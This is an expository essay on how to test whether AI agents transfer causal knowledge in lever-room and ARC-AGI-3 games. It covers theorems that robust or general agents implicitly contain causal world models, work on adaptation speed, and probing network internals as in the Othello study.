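The missing comparison would be easy to make with software agents. An experimenter could let a model play three levels with the adapter and then make three copies of it. The first would start level four with everything intact, the second with only its notes, and the third with nothing. All three would keep their full history *within* the new level. The difference in performance between the first and third copies would measure what the earlier levels contributed, and the second copy's performance would show how much of that the notes had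 captured.

The semi-private games keep a model from memorising solutions, but a company could still train it on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something similar happened with the earlier ARC tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their standard numbering of colours, which wasn't in its prompt. Success on a new game would still be real after such training, but part of the transfer would come from the training games, and a model that starts at level four with an empty history would still have that part.

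The games also contain little like incongruent transfer. Their levels build on one another, so a player who has understood a rule correctly can usually keep it. Opus 4.7 had to give up its theory in ka59 only because the theory had always been wrong. To test whether a model can abandon a rule that used to be right, the designers could change a rule without notice at the start of a level, for instance by making the key that rotated an object push it instead. They would also need to test players who never learned the old rule, since the altered level might simply be harder.

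## What successful transfer proves about the agent's model of the world

An agent that keeps succeeding while its environment changes probably knows something about how the environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. If an agent does well after every change in a sufficiently rich set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. But the theorem assumes success across far more changes than any lever-room experiment makes, and it doesn't show how the agent represents this knowledge.

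### The theorem

Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its reward depends on that decision and on some of the variables.

An experimenter can change the environment by a *local intervention*, which fixes a variable or shifts its values without reference to the other variables. Jamming a lever is an example. The experimenter can also mix two interventions, using one with probability *q* and the other with probability 1 − *q*. The agent knows which change σ the experimenter has made, and for every σ it must satisfy

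expected reward of the agent ≥ expected reward of the best policy − δ

The shortfall δ is the agent's maximum regret. For almost all environments, the agent's choices determine an approximate network of the variables that affect the reward. The error in each of the network's probabilities has an upper bound that is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct network can work out low-regret choices for every such change to the environment.

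### How a bet reveals a probability

Suppose someone else operates two levers, A and B, on a slightly unreliable lock. The agent only bets on whether B will be free to move, and earns one point if it is right. Let *p* be the probability that B is free after A has been pushed, and suppose the agent bets "free" in this case.

The experimenter now announces a lottery. With probability *q*, someone will push A and leave B to respond. Otherwise, someone will jam B. The probability that B is free is then *qp*, so a good agent bets "free" when *qp* is above 1/2 and "stuck" when it is below. It switches at

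*q* = 1/(2*p*)

The experimenter tries many lotteries and finds that the agent switches at *q* = 0.625, so *p* must be 0.8. The agent never stated a probability, but it needed equivalent information to switch at the right point.

A similar lottery with A held in place might show that B is free only 10% of the time. Pushing A therefore helps free B, because both lotteries would have given the same probability if A had no effect on B.

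The experimenter can then work backwards to the causes of A. Suppose the agent's bets imply that B is free 38% of the time when nobody interferes. If *x* is the probability that A is pushed, then 0.8*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.38, so *x* = 0.4. The full proof follows the arrows backwards in this way, starting with the variables that directly affect the reward.

An imperfect agent gives a less exact answer. If δ is 0.05, the agent may choose the worse bet whenever the two differ by at most 0.05 points in expected reward. It could then switch anywhere between *q* = 0.594 and *q* = 0.656, so the experimenter learns only that *p* is between 0.76 and 0.84. If pushing A raised the probability only from 0.78 to 0.80, the experimenter couldn't tell whether it had any effect.

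### How far a lever-room test falls short

| The theorem assumes | In the lever rooms |
|---|---|
| Low regret after every mixture of local interventions | Two structures, and one test room for each trained person |
| The set of variables stays the same | A fourth active lever appears |
| The decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the reward | Every successful push changes the room |
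| The agent knows what changed and gets no further practice | Nobody announces the change, and players have 30 attempts |
| The best decision depends on how the environment behaves | True overall, but not for the first pair of pushes |

The biggest mismatch is in the kind of change the theorem covers. Richens and Everitt note that changing the set of variables isn't naturally an intervention, so the theorem doesn't cover adding a lever. It also doesn't cover a switch from CC to CE, because a local intervention can cut a lever off from whatever unlocks it but can't make it depend on a different lever.

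In the theorem, the experimenter keeps the rule fixed and disturbs the parts to find out whether the agent knows the rule. Incongruent transfer replaces the rule, so an agent could know everything about CC rooms and still do badly in a CE room.

A test closer to the theorem would disturb a room whose structure and roles the player already knows. For example, the experimenter could start a CC room with L0 already pushed, tell the player this, and allow only two actions. A player who understands that L0 unlocks the others would push one of them and then the door, while one who knows only the usual sequence would waste an action on L0.

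The existing tests require much less. An agent can do well in both CC4 and CE4 without knowing that one lever unlocks another. It can keep the first lever of a successful pair and change the second, and if that fails, keep the second and change the first.

The 30 attempts also make success harder to interpret, because a player can learn the structure in the test room itself. Richens and Everitt allow for this when they apply their theorem to transfer learning. If a learner receives data from the new environment, success implies only that the old and new data together reveal the causal structure. An experimenter must still compare congruent, incongruent and baseline groups to find out what the player had learned before entering the test room.

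Other differences matter less. One objection, raised in a LessWrong summary of *Robust agents learn causal world models*, is that real agents have to detect changes with their own senses. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unannounced change is strictly harder than coping with an announced one, so an agent that manages it must know at least as much. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, as pushes do in a lever room.

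### Many goals in one environment

The lever-room experiments change the room but keep the same goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The agent can pursue any goal of at most *n* sequential steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The paper proves that the agent's choices reveal how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

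The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose that a lever moves on 80% of pushes. Before pushing it ten times, the agent must commit to either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. More than seven pushes succeed with probability 0.68, and more than eight with probability 0.38. An ideal agent therefore switches to "at most *r*" at *r* = 8, which shows that the lever's success rate is between about 0.74 and 0.84.

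For a true probability *P*, the general bound is

error ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,001 steps. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need such a model. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing an agent of this kind that always chooses optimally, whatever the probabilities are.

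The main obstacle to applying this result to lever rooms is that players have only one goal, so the experimenter can't compare their choices across goals. Attempts are also short, but that matters less because, if a lock never fails, *P* is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero for any *n* above 1.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions. In random environments with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals of every length. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

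Adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a lamp lights at the moment a lever moves. An agent can plan for any goal involving the lamp and lever without knowing which controls the other, but it needs to know once somebody jams the lever.

Later work relaxed the assumptions further. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that choose partly at random or can't see everything, and requires success at fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average. It also shows that when part of the environment is hidden, such an agent needs memory to distinguish situations that call for different predictions.

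The agent in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is even more like a lever-room player, because it isn't told which environment it is in. It observes only its own history, so any information it has about that environment must be in its memory.

Nayebi also points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its tasks never test. A player who has seen only CC rooms, for example, has had no reason to distinguish "the first lever unlocks the second" from "this is the order that works".

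### Knowledge in the choices and knowledge in the mind

Even complete success under the theorem's conditions would not show how the agent stores what it knows. An agent that looked up its decisions in a table listing the best one for every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem, and an experimenter could calculate the causal model from its choices. But nothing in the agent would need to correspond to a lever, a role or an arrow.

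The LessWrong summary therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. It takes the term to mean that the agent's thinking uses a distinct part that represents the world. The theorem shows only that somebody else can construct a model from the agent's behaviour, using variables the experimenter has chosen. With different variables, the same agent would yield a different model.

Richens and Everitt make the narrower claim that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. The 2025 paper states that its theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The objection therefore mainly concerns how people might read the results and doesn't affect the proofs.

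The table is also an unlikely explanation for an agent that handles many new rooms, since the agent would have had to acquire all the entries somehow. But how unlikely it is depends on how the agent learned and how much it can store, which are left out of the theorem by design.

### Does fast adaptation reveal the right structure?

The theorems concern agents that already perform well after a change. Lever-room experiments mostly measure how fast a learner improves, so inferring anything about its model from them requires a different argument. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) proposed that a model with the right causal structure adapts faster because fewer of its parts have to change.

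In one example, rain causes people to open umbrellas. One model stores the probability of rain and the probability of open umbrellas given the weather. Another reverses the direction, storing the probability of open umbrellas and the probability of rain given whether umbrellas are open. Both can fit the same data perfectly.

Suppose that it rains on 20% of days, and that people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The climate then changes so that it rains on 60% of days, while people's habits stay the same:

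| Stored probability | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Right direction** | | |
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Umbrella, if rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Umbrella, if dry | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Wrong direction** | | |
| Umbrella | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Rain, if umbrella | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Rain, if no umbrella | 0.03 | 0.14 |

If the cause and the effect can each take *N* values, the right model has to change *N* − 1 numbers and the wrong model has to change all *N*² − 1. With two values, that is 1 against 3, and with ten it is 9 against 99.

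Bengio and colleagues also proved that training does not systematically change the parts of the right model that are still correct. In 10,000 simulations with ten values, the right model typically adapted faster than the wrong one. The difference was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples. With enough data both models performed equally well, so an experimenter who measured performance only after long practice would miss the effect.

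#### When the wrong model is faster

Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, showed that counting the parameters that must change isn't a sound way to predict how fast a model adapts. Standard guarantees for this kind of training depend on how far the parameters have to move, not on how many have to move. One parameter that starts far from its correct value can take longer to learn than several that start close to theirs.

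The conclusion still holds when only the cause changes. For variables with *N* values, the squared distance is at least *N* times as large for the wrong model. But when the effect changes, either model can have the advantage.

The umbrella example can show both cases. Suppose that the weather stays as it was, but a new rule makes people open umbrellas at random on a fixed share of days, whatever the weather. The table gives the total squared distance that each model's parameters have to move, measured in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

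| Change | Right direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 60% of days instead of 20% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| Umbrellas on 50% of days, whatever the weather | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| Umbrellas on 95% of days, whatever the weather | 27.0 | 25.6 |

In the last row, only two numbers have to change in the right model, compared with three in the wrong one. The wrong model still starts closer to its target values, because the right model's probability of an umbrella on a dry day has to rise from 10% to 95%.

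These distances determine only a guarantee about training speed, but Le Priol and colleagues found that they correlated with actual speed in simulations. With 20 values and probabilities drawn uniformly from all possibilities, the right model adapted faster when the cause changed, and the wrong model adapted faster when the effect changed. The right model was faster on average over an equal mixture of both changes. With a different way of drawing the probabilities, the right model had a slight advantage when the cause changed and none when the effect changed.

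How quickly an agent adapts to a single change is weak evidence that it learned the right structure, unless the observer knows what changed. Inferring structure from speed is harder still in lever rooms, because going from a common-cause (CC) to a common-effect (CE) structure changes which levers depend on which. An agent with an accurate model of CC may have more to revise than one that never learned the structure.

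*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (2022) found that causal models adapted only slightly faster than other models built from separate parts. The location of their updates distinguished them more clearly, because the updates were concentrated in the parts that the intervention had affected. An observer needs access to the parameters to see this.

### Looking for roles inside a network

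Researchers can also examine what a network computes while it acts. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 example in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they edited it, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even for positions outside the range of its training data.

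When researchers changed the network's representation of the board, its predictions changed as expected, so the network must have been using the representation to predict moves. This is stronger evidence than being able to read the board from the network's activity, because the information could be there without the network using it.

A similar experiment could look for roles in a network that plays lever rooms from memory. After the network has pushed a few levers, the researchers would train a simple decoder to read from its activity which lever is L0. They would test the decoder on layouts it wasn't trained on, to check that it hasn't only learned which positions L0 tends to occupy.

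Researchers would then edit the network's activity so that it marked lever C as L0 instead of lever A. A network that uses roles should then push C first and A second in a CC room, and A first and C second in a CE room. If the same edit worked in new layouts and with an extra lever, the network would have something much like a schema. A network that had stored only action sequences might change its next push after an edit, but would not be expected to reorder the pushes correctly for each structure.

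Examining an agent's internals can also reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have an accurate model and still fail because it plans badly. The theorems can't guarantee that the model is recoverable from such an agent's choices, but a decoder might find it.

This method is limited because researchers usually decide in advance what to look for, and because a powerful decoder may work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. Richens and colleagues add that the Othello example shows that the network represents the current state, but not that it represents how actions change that state. Finding L0 would have the same limitation, so researchers would also need to look for the network's prediction of what a push will unlock.

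They also warn of circular reasoning, because expecting a network to respond sensibly to an edited representation comes close to assuming that it already has a causal model. The risk is smaller if the researchers write down the predicted pushes before making the edit, because the network can then fail the test.
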